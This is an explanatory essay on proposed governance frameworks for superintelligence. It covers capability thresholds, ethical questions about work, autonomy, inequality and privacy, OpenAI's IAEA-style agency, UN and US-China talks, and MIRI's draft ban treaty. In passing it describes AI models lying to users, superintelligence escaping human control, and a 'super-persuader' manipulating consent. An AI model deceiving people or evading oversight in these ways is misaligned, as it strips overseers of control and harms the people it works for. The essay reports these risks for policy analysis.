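# Governance Frameworks Proposed for Superintelligence and the Ethical Questions They Must Answer

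## What superintelligence means and which questions a framework must answer

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms the most capable people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built one yet, but several companies are trying. Since 2023, those companies, research groups, campaigners and legislators have proposed plans for governing it. The plans range from an international inspectorate to an outright ban, and some focus more on who should own such a system and receive its earnings than on its dangers. Each plan is a governance framework, a proposed set of rules and institutions for deciding who may build or use advanced AI, under what checks, and who benefits.

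The usual point of comparison for superintelligence is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system roughly as capable as people across most economically valuable work. AGI matches human capabilities and superintelligence exceeds them, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Shifts Attention to Superintelligence in 2025*. How far it must exceed them is less settled. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) describes systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for a prohibition, sets the bar at outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks, according to Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. OpenAI's 2026 definition, as reported by The Decoder, is more demanding because the system must beat the smartest humans even when they have AI to help them.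 That bar rises as the AI tools available to people improve. A statute would have to choose between the institute's definition and OpenAI's, because a system could meet the first for some time before it met the second.

As of December 2026, superintelligence looks close. In November, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude, the company's AI model, proved the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis (ETV Bharat, *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026). On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which in testing had put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). On 5 November, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had reported that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times their rate before October 2025, and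 that most of the speed-up came from AI itself. Human researchers still direct that work (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

Anyone who writes a rule for superintelligence has to say where it begins to apply. One option is a compute threshold, a number of training calculations above which special rules apply. The unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as one addition or multiplication. Compute thresholds are attractive because a regulator can count calculations before anyone knows what the finished model can do. In 2023, OpenAI suggested that an international authority should oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as compute.

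By late November 2026, OpenAI wanted to measure ability more directly. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposes successive capability thresholds based mainly on perplexity, a score for how well a language model predicts text. If the model gives the actual words of a passage the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A perplexity of 10 means that the model predicts, on average, as well as someone choosing among ten equally likely next words, so a lower score is better. Whether compute or perplexity would work as a legal measure is disputed.

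A threshold is of little use if nobody can tell who has crossed it, so parties to an agreement need ways to verify that the others are keeping it, such as inspecting data centres, auditing developers or tracking where chips and electricity go. Much of what this requires has yet to be built. A strategy paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation, recommends that the United States invest in technology to verify potential agreements, according to a summary in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026). Even evaluators with generous access may be unable to publish their evidence. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it could help rival developers. METR could publish its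 conclusions about risk, but outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind them.

### Four ethical questions

Most frameworks begin from the fear that people will lose control of superintelligence, with human extinction as the worst case. But a framework that prevents this also changes how people live, and so does superintelligence that arrives safely. Hardin lists economic displacement, lost freedoms, and eroded dignity and control alongside extinction among the concerns behind the institute's call for a prohibition. Four questions cover most of these concerns, and each framework must answer all of them.

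A framework must answer what will replace the income people lose when machines take over their jobs, and what will replace the other goods of work. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, picture cheap machines that could substitute for almost all human labour, including scientific research, except where customers want something made by a person. OpenAI conceded in November 2025 that the basic bargain between the economy and society might have to change, according to Rediff (2025). By April 2026 the company wanted to rethink everything from the tax system to the length of the workday, reports Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*. Income is easier to replace than the other goods of work, because a monthly payment can match a lost wage. Such a payment can do little to replace the skill, company, daily structure and knowledge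 of being needed that work also gives people. It can also do little to replace their leverage, since a workforce that can strike has a hold over employers and governments that people living on an allowance do not have.

Autonomy has two levels. Personal autonomy is a person's ability to form and act on their own judgement, and collective self-government is a people's ability to make and revise the decisions that bind them. One can exist without the other. A benevolent machine administrator might leave everyone free to choose a career, a faith and a spouse, while nobody could vote it out. The AI industry is debating this issue. *Being Against Handoverism*, by thezvi, describes a quarrel at the end of 2026 over "handoverism", the plan to let AI systems take charge, and argues that AI companies have no better plan. OpenAI wants evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative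 to people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system (one that reliably pursues what its makers intend) if it were far beyond their understanding.

Self-government also raises the question of which peoples get a say. On 29 September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" pledge at the White House. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that governments of the Global South could only watch, although the companies' products also reach their citizens.

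The inequality question is who owns the gains from AI. The effect on inequality depends largely on the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. Wages are spread more evenly than capital income, so a falling labour share widens inequality even if wages and capital income are each distributed as before. In a hypothetical country where the richest tenth receives 30% of all wages and 70% of all capital income, that tenth takes 46% of national income when the labour share is 60%. If AI pushes the labour share down to 10%, the same people take 66%. The problem is worse between countries, because a government can tax only the owners within its reach, and a country without AI companies or data centres may have little to tax.

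Privacy, in this setting, concerns who is watched to enforce the rules. OpenAI argued in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. The company had an interest in saying so, but its reasons, that superintelligence costs less to build every year and that the number of builders is rising, bear on any strict rule. Watching a few dozen enormous data centres intrudes on only a few dozen companies, but if a modest cluster of chips is one day enough, enforcement will mean watching a great many ordinary people and firms.

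### What Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn asked of a framework

A 2020 paper by Bostrom and colleagues, then AI governance researchers at Oxford University, is the fullest early attempt to set out what such a framework must do for people. It refined a 2016 draft. They used the term governance broadly, to include norms that arise among companies, investors and charities as well as the acts of states. They assumed, without arguing for it, that superintelligence would arrive this century.

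Their method was a way around moral disagreement. Egalitarians and libertarians will never agree on how much economic equality matters, so the three asked how anyone's view should shift under the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. If X is the weight a person gives to some goal today and Y is those circumstances, the person should give the goal a new weight, f_Y(X). If f simply adds something to X, for example, everybody should care more about equality than they do now, wherever they started. The three called this a "vector field" after the diagrams in which an arrow at every point shows which way to move. The method works only if the arrows follow a pattern. If every ideology needed its own separate correction, f would be just a lookup table. They also left out any shift that nobody would want everyone to make. For example, superintelligence might give two rivals each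 a stronger reason to attack the other, but neither would want both to attack more.

What came out was a list of desiderata, or desirable qualities, in four groups.

**Efficiency** concerns the total benefit available to share. Speed matters more than usual because the ceiling on growth is so high, and because medicine might advance fast enough to save people now alive. Safety matters more because the risk of extinction is, on the paper's assumptions, not very small. Stability matters more because change could outrun treaties and laws, which take years or decades to make. The awkward item is what Bostrom and colleagues call conditional stabilisation. Suppose superintelligence led to a weapon that could destroy humanity and that almost anyone could build cheaply. Somebody would then need the power to step in, whether through a single world authority, intensive global surveillance or the suppression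 of dangerous knowledge. This power is supposed to be limited by the condition that drastic action is right only if catastrophe would otherwise follow. But someone must judge whether the condition holds, probably in a hurry and on secret evidence, and the paper contains no procedure for that. Bostrom and colleagues do warn that automated surveillance could let a regime hold on to power without the support of the public or of other elites.

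**Allocation** concerns who gets what. Their central example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She bears a share of the risk that superintelligence goes wrong, without having agreed to it, so fairness requires that she also share in the benefits if it goes right. Compensation ordinarily comes after the damage, but this damage might leave nobody to compensate, so they want everyone who bears the risk to have a claim on the benefits.

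Sharing can also be in people's own interest. While nobody knows who will win, most people would be better off agreeing to share, as a kind of insurance, because an extra million means far less to a billionaire than to a poor person. Similarly, most people would choose certain power over their own life rather than a 10% chance of power over ten lives, though the expected value is the same. This argument was stronger in 2016, when nobody could say who would build advanced AI. In late 2026 a few companies are visibly ahead, and those that already expect to win are harder to persuade to share.

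Their last point about allocation comes from abundance. Paying each of the world's 7.6 billion people $40,000 a year would cost about $304 trillion, which was impossible in 2017, when world output was $81 trillion. For the payments to take only 5% of output, the world economy would have to reach about $6 quadrillion, roughly six doublings from its 2017 size. At the past century's pace of one doubling of output per person every 35 years, that would take about two centuries. Bostrom and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson, who expects human-level machines to make the economy double every year or even every month.

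If he is right, it would matter less than it does today how generous rich countries are. In an economy that large, 0.1% of a rich state's output might end poverty everywhere, so it would matter most that the state gives something. The paper calls this "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity. However, the idea covers only goods that money can buy. A guaranteed $40,000 would make a person comfortable in a world that one company owned, but would give that person no say in how it was run. The insurance argument therefore extends to power as well as wealth, and the paper has a separate desideratum, continuity, against needless concentration of either.

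**Population** looks like the strangest group because it concerns beings that may not exist yet. If some AI systems can suffer, computer operators could mistreat them in enormous numbers and out of sight, so governance should prevent what the paper calls "mind crime". Digital minds can also be copied, so if they had votes, whoever could pay for the most copies would win the election. A democracy would have to deny votes to beings that are like voters in every relevant way, restrict the creation of new ones, or let voting power go to the highest bidder. Digital populations could create this problem almost at once, rather than over generations as human populations do.

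**Process** concerns how decisions are made. The paper's wish list includes technical understanding, wisdom, a capacity for rapid and decisive action (or else a way of slowing the technology until slower institutions can cope), and rules that can adapt. Even basic principles such as consent and voting might have to change. Consent makes many dealings acceptable that would be wrong if forced, but it would no longer do so if a "super-persuader" could talk almost anyone into almost anything. People might then need a trusted AI adviser before a signature counted, much as the law already protects children from bad bargains. Voting might also lose some of its justification if a machine could work out what people want more accurately than an election does, though taking part in politics may be worth something in itself. These examples bear directly on the autonomy question, and the paper offers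 them as illustrations without taking a side.

The list is presented as incomplete, and *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, complains that it is unclear what portion of the key desiderata the list is thought to cover. Two absences matter for the four questions. Privacy has no entry of its own, and surveillance appears as a tool for stabilisation and a danger in the wrong hands, but never as a harm to the people being watched. Work appears almost entirely as a source of income, so a society that gave everyone a high income but needed no one to work could still do well on the list. The list also doesn't rank its goals. Its arrows show which way to move on each goal, but not what to give up when two of them conflict, as speed and safety plainly do.

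### The test for each proposal

Criteria as general as these need turning into things one can ask of a particular plan. Five are enough:

- Who decides? A full answer names the body that can permit, halt or reverse the development of superintelligence, and says how the people it binds can replace it.
- Who owns? This covers the systems themselves and the companies behind them, and whether anyone outside a few rich countries holds a stake.
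- Who is paid? The plan should say where the money comes from, who receives it, and whether they have a right to it or depend on somebody's goodwill.
- Who is watched? It may be a handful of companies or everyone with a computer, and it matters who sees the results and what else they may do with them.
- When do the rules take effect? They may start on a date, at a threshold, or only after something has gone wrong.

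Under the White House pledge, for example, Görgen says that the companies' own boards carry out the audits, and no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. The companies therefore both make the decisions and oversee themselves.

Timing is the easiest of the five to neglect, and the evidence is split. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, put the chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their biggest reason, given in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, was METR's study of Anthropic. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, answers that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work than such forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. Both sides could be right about what they have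 measured, because they are looking at different companies. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because Anthropic has not published the same detail. A treaty that takes five years to negotiate and ratify might arrive in time if Naam is right, but years too late if Lifland and colleagues are.

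## An international inspection agency: OpenAI's 2023 proposal

On 22 May 2023, less than six months after the launch of ChatGPT, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman (chief executive), Greg Brockman (president) and Ilya Sutskever (then chief scientist) called for an international agency that could inspect the companies building superintelligence. In a short post on OpenAI's website, they wrote that it was conceivable that within ten years AI systems would surpass experts in most fields and carry out as much productive activity as one of the largest corporations. Because the risks might be existential, they argued, the world could not just react to accidents as they happened. They modelled the proposed agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs.

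### The proposal

The three founders first wanted the leading developers to coordinate. Major governments could set up a joint project that included existing efforts, or everyone could agree to limit how fast capability at the frontier grows each year. If C₀ is the capability of the best system today and g is the agreed yearly rate, nobody may have a system above C₀(1 + g)^t after t years. Because this limit sets no permanent ceiling, the parties would have to agree on how fast society can adjust, but not on how much intelligence is too much. They would also need a scale for measuring growth, which the founders didn't name in 2023.

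The perplexity-based thresholds that Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026 would require developers to stop at each one until they could show that their safeguards were sufficient. A dangerous system should therefore not arrive until somebody has made the case for it, whereas a yearly limit would only delay it.

The second part of the 2023 plan was an agency that could inspect systems in any project above the threshold, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely a company deployed a system, and set how securely the company had to guard it. The founders expected companies to start by voluntarily adopting parts of what the agency might one day require, and individual countries to then turn those parts into law. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licences or audits, because the founders judged the risks of the AI of 2023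 to be similar to those of other internet technologies.

Finally, OpenAI called for research into how to make a superintelligence safe, which it described as an open question. The agency would depend on the answer, because inspectors can check compliance with a safety standard only if someone knows how a safe superintelligence would behave in tests.

### How the nuclear agency works

The IAEA grew out of a failed plan for stricter international control. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear production. The Soviet Union, which was working on its own bomb, refused. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a more modest and more attractive plan, in which countries would contribute nuclear material to an agency that would help others use it for electricity, medicine and farming. The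 agency opened in 1957 to spread the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology and to check that nobody diverted its help to weapons.

Inspections became widespread only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept IAEA checks, known as safeguards, on all their nuclear material. In return they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to help them with it and to negotiate towards disarmament.

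Safeguards are largely bookkeeping. A government declares what nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements. For each site they calculate:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 400 kg of nuclear material, receives 100 kg and ships out 90 kg, it should have 410 kg left. If inspectors find 409 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. Small gaps are normal because no measurement is exact, so the inspectors check whether the gap is larger than measurement error could explain. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly the amount that could be made into a bomb. Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

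This works only for material that a country declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting for years. In 1997 the IAEA therefore adopted the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors wider access and lets them take samples to look for undeclared work. The agency still cannot force a country to comply. Its board can report a violator to the UN Security Council, as it did with North Korea in 1993. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

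### Compute in place of uranium

In OpenAI's version, computing power plays the part of uranium. The three founders thought that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" towards making the agency practicable. There is something to this. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, and a large training run needs a great many of them in one place, or in a few places, drawing a lot of electricity. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has can work out the most it could have done with them:

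total calculations = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of time in use × seconds

For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and are busy 40% of the time will do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If each chip and its cooling need 1.4 kilowatts, the site draws 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a power company.

The comparison gets weaker after that. A nuclear inspector can tell from a sample how far uranium has been enriched, but chips carry no trace of what they have calculated. The same machines can forecast weather or train a forbidden model, so an inspector would need access to a company's records and software as well as its buildings. Companies guard their records and software closely, as METR found when Anthropic redacted its evidence.

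The amount of computation needed to build superintelligence also keeps falling, whereas a bomb will need about as much plutonium in 2040 as it does today. If better methods cut the computation needed for some dangerous ability to a third of the previous year's amount each year, a threshold set in exactly the right place would be 81 times too high after four years. The agency could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would subject more people to monitoring.

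Copying is an even harder problem. Nuclear bookkeeping works because nobody can duplicate a kilogram of plutonium, but a finished model is a file that a thief can copy without removing the original. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, considers an IAEA for AI unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). An agency that counted chips might detect someone training a new model, but it would have little chance of detecting a stolen one running on a modest number of machines.

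A political difference seems at least as serious as the technical ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty puts the heaviest inspections on countries that do not have nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspectors only at facilities they choose to offer. An AI agency would instead have to begin with the countries that are ahead, above all the United States and China. Both have a veto in the UN Security Council, so either could block action against itself if the agency relied on the Council for enforcement, as the IAEA does.

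### Existential risk and nothing else

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wanted the agency to focus on existential risk and to leave other matters, such as what an AI should be allowed to say, to individual countries.

A narrow agency is easier to create than a broad one because governments that disagree about free speech or religion can still agree that nobody should be able to wipe out humanity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the same reasoning in September 2026 when he asked governments to start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). A narrow agency can also hire for one kind of expertise, and it gives governments less reason to fear that inspectors will interfere in their domestic affairs.

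The drawback is that nobody is responsible for the rest. Speech is a convenient example because France and Japan can have different rules about it without doing each other much harm, but a system run in one country can eliminate jobs in another. Suppose a company in Nairobi replaces its payroll clerks with a system that runs in California, and the agency has correctly found the system safe. The plan still leaves Kenya's government to support the clerks, while most of the profit goes to a company it may be unable to tax.

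A defender could reasonably reply that other bodies should handle tax and employment, just as the IAEA doesn't set electricity prices, but the founders didn't name any. The IAEA is also an awkward precedent for leaving distribution out. Eisenhower's offer succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed partly because it gave other countries access to nuclear technology in exchange for inspection, and the treaty made the same exchange. If that is what persuaded countries to accept inspectors, an AI agency may also have to offer them a share in the benefits. A country with no AI industry has little to inspect, but it might have chips, electricity or land for data centres, and it would need a reason to refuse a company that wanted to build there to escape the rules.

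The narrow mandate may also miss a danger that Altman now emphasises. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he named two main risks, losing control of the future to AI and AI putting power in too few hands. An agency that looked only for existential risk might approve a superintelligence that obeyed its owner perfectly, and the owner could then use it to dominate everyone else.

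The founders said that the most powerful systems needed strong public oversight, and that people around the world should decide democratically on the "bounds and defaults" for AI. They admitted that they did not know how to design a mechanism for this, but they planned to experiment, and OpenAI and others have since tried several forms of public input. It is also unclear which decisions belong to individual countries and which to the whole world. The founders wanted each country to decide what an AI may say and the whole world to decide its defaults, but a default that makes a chatbot refuse to discuss some subject falls under both.

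### The agency without inspectors

Altman kept returning to the idea, but its form changed. In February 2026 he told a summit in New Delhi that the world needed something similar to the IAEA, as Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports. By July, in the *Financial Times*, he was proposing a forum led by the United States. It would set standards, analyse risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that joined and followed the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Offering access in return for following rules repeats the old nuclear bargain, but with one country leading the body that makes the offer.

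Simon Chesterman, of the National University of Singapore, and the computer scientist Wendy Hall objected within days that the plan left out the United Nations. Both had taken part in the UN's advisory body on AI. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) call for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency representing the whole world. They see the main conflict as between public authority and private companies more than between China and the West. They argue that most governments cannot meaningfully regulate advanced AI and will end up importing rules that others wrote.

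Chesterman and Hall's agency would have a wider purpose than OpenAI's, including a fairer distribution of the gains, but it would have weaker powers and would not license every model. Its staff would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help poorer governments build expertise, and give everyone a trusted place to share information about risks. Chesterman and Hall would begin with a coalition of willing countries, such as Britain, France, India, Japan and Singapore, so that the United States and China could not delay the start.

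This could probably begin sooner than a universal treaty, but the two countries that matter most for safety would be outside it at first. It would also do little for the payroll clerk in Nairobi. Chesterman and Hall cite labour market disruption as a reason to act, and training Kenya's regulators would be useful, but none of the agency's tasks would move money from the countries that gain to those that lose.

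### The Security Council, September 2026

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council met to discuss the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Stanciuc, citing the monitoring group Security Council Report, describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on that subject. France called the meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Altman and Amodei both asked governments to step in. Their requests were more modest than the agency proposed in 2023. Altman wanted common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. Amodei asked for systems for evaluation and verification in addition to his proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who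 co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a shared definition of an AI incident and a common way to report one.

The United States rejected the central idea. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control did not justify constraining AI with new global structures. He wanted each government to build its own expertise and institutions and share good practice with the others, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that, the day before, President Trump told the General Assembly he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology.

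Kratsios also argued that people cannot effectively regulate a technology they do not yet fully understand, as 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026) reports. This is a fair warning against detailed rules that might turn out to be wrong, but it is less convincing against inspection, which is one way governments come to understand a technology. Negotiators approved the IAEA's statute in October 1956, the same month that Britain opened Calder Hall, the first industrial-scale nuclear power station. However, physicists already understood the bomb very well by then, and researchers do not understand large AI models that well.

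China took a different position. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, but China did not endorse an inspectorate. He also urged countries to promote open-source models, which fit badly with an agency like the one OpenAI proposed because inspectors cannot restrict where people use a model once anyone can download it.

### Washington and Beijing

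Two days later the American and Chinese governments agreed on something much smaller. After a summit in Washington, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for artificial intelligence in general, so despite the name, the talks are not specifically about machines that outperform all humans. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and the Chinese version calls it an "AI Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

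VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that by mid-November the channel was still not working and officials were relying on direct contact with one another. The two sides planned to discuss sharing methods for testing advanced systems. On 20 November, after meeting President Xi Jinping again in Shenzhen, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", but he gave no details of their contents or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that he had told Fox News both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. The two leaders also reached an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions.

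A hotline falls far short of an inspectorate because it operates after something has gone wrong and depends on the government responsible choosing to call. But small steps like this have led to larger ones before. Washington and Moscow set up their own hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and five years later they were the main sponsors of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. With AI, there may be less than five years to take the next step.

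In November the United States signed a declaration with nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, to protect AI supply chains and stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. Enforcing it would require much the same knowledge of who has which chips as an inspection agency would need. But the declaration serves one group of countries, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded by criticising closed and exclusive groupings.

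### Where the plan stands in December 2026

The first stage of the 2023 plan, in which companies act voluntarily, is taking shape. According to 龙, in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are preparing a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch around the turn of the year. It would support independent assessors working inside each company and set rules for reporting incidents. The companies still disagree about whether it should run its own tests or leave them to others. Anthropic has also sent American legislators a draft bill that belongs to the second stage. It would let the Commerce Department halt the training or use of a model that might cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

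The international stage has no such momentum. In October 2026 Altman told his staff that the industry was discussing three ways to develop AI safely, and that he leaned towards an agency like the IAEA. The second option was to merge the leading laboratories, and the third, which he called obviously bad, was for a single company to pull ahead and destroy its rivals' chips. He said that OpenAI had to choose a path within a year but could not give ground to competitors in the meantime. The agency is supposed to free companies from this competitive pressure, but the pressure also makes them reluctant to go first.

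OpenAI did go first once, when it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what Altman and Brockman call a "real competitive cost". In their post of 30 November, they complain that they make important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. That is the strongest argument for inspectors, yet they leave inspectors out. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

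In *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, Robert Trager, an Oxford specialist in the international governance of AI, suggested a way to do without international inspectors. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, sees little hope for now that the United States and China will sign a binding treaty on the pace of AI. He wants an international standards body modelled on those that govern finance, aviation and shipping. His main precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to combat money laundering. It assesses whether governments regulate their banks properly and puts those that fail on a public "grey" or "black" list, according to a Bulgarian summary of the essay, *Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*. Banks then avoid the listed countries. About 200 jurisdictions now apply the Task Force's standards.

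Trager's body would do the same for AI. Members would ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside safety evaluations, and strictly supervise AI that improves itself. They would trade AI technology only with countries that met the standards. He thinks governments could set this up within months, which makes it the only version of the agency with much chance of existing before superintelligence does. But a blacklist works best against countries that need the members more than the members need them. Kenya would have to comply, but it is harder to see which countries would stop buying chips and models from the United States if it refused.

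## A ban: the draft treaty from MIRI and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

An inspection agency would let companies keep building superintelligence as long as they met its safety standards. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, thinks that nobody knows enough to write those standards. In November 2025 its technical governance team proposed stopping the work until somebody does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft of the agreement and a commentary.

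Scher and colleagues base their case on how AI is made. An automated training process adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model does well at its tasks, and nobody can simply write a chosen goal into the weights. Companies still cannot reliably stop their models from lying to users, which ought to be an easier problem. Scher and colleagues therefore expect superintelligence to arrive before anyone can make it safe, and they think it could plausibly lead to human extinction. They write that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, whereas nuclear regulators take strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely and millions of times less deadly.

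The 10% is a guess, and many researchers would guess lower. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more, so most put it lower. But the argument would still hold with a lower number, since the nuclear industry would not accept even a 1% chance of killing everyone.

### How the MIRI agreement would work

The United States and China would lead the coalition, because neither could prevent superintelligence alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if American companies paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

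The agreement would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. These limits are low enough that some existing models exceed them. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released that August, took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods keep making models of a given size more capable. Any fixed limit is unlikely to last, and they expect the parties to change it.

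The members' intelligence agencies and police would then have to find existing AI chips and move them into monitored sites. They would combine sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers' tips and short-notice inspections to locate the chips. Officials would track new chips from the factory.

Running a finished model, called inference, would remain legal, so once inspectors had located the chips, they would first check whether a site was running old models or training new ones. The two look different from outside because training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while chips used for inference can work in small groups.

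These limits would fail if researchers kept finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computation. The agreement would therefore ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. For example, a method for training large models on scattered home computers would speed up development and help cheaters avoid detection. Officials would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers to detect violations.

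Members could respond to countries that refused to cooperate by restricting exports of chips and chip-making equipment, imposing sanctions and denying visas. If that failed, they would disrupt the AI project. Disruption could mean sabotage, as when the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, or bombing, as when Israeli aircraft struck an Iraqi reactor in 1981. An attack on a nuclear-armed country's data centres could start a war, which Scher and colleagues name as one of the dangers of the present race. They admit that governments do not yet have the will to sign such an agreement, so they also describe how to reach it in stages.

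### The treaty on the book's website

In September 2025, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The book's website carries a separate draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The two drafts have the same main training limits, and both would require chips to be monitored and restrict research. They differ mostly in who would be in charge.

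Scher and colleagues propose a top council of the United States and China, with room to add other countries. They argue that the rules can change faster when fewer governments have to agree. The book's treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency in which every member country has one vote at an annual conference. A council of 15 would supervise the agency's staff, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for countries elected by the conference. No council member would have a veto, so eight members could approve a surprise inspection of an American or Chinese site over that country's objection. This is fairer to other countries, but it gives the two that matter most a reason not to sign.

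In an emergency, the director-general under the book's treaty could immediately lower the limits on training or chips, or forbid a new kind of research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and if the council could not reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority would decide. The treaty would also make prosecution easier by presuming that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

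Countries that stayed out of the treaty would lose access to AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence if unsupervised. This resembles the nuclear bargain, except that many countries already have the technology on offer, so the incentive to join would be the threat of losing it.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

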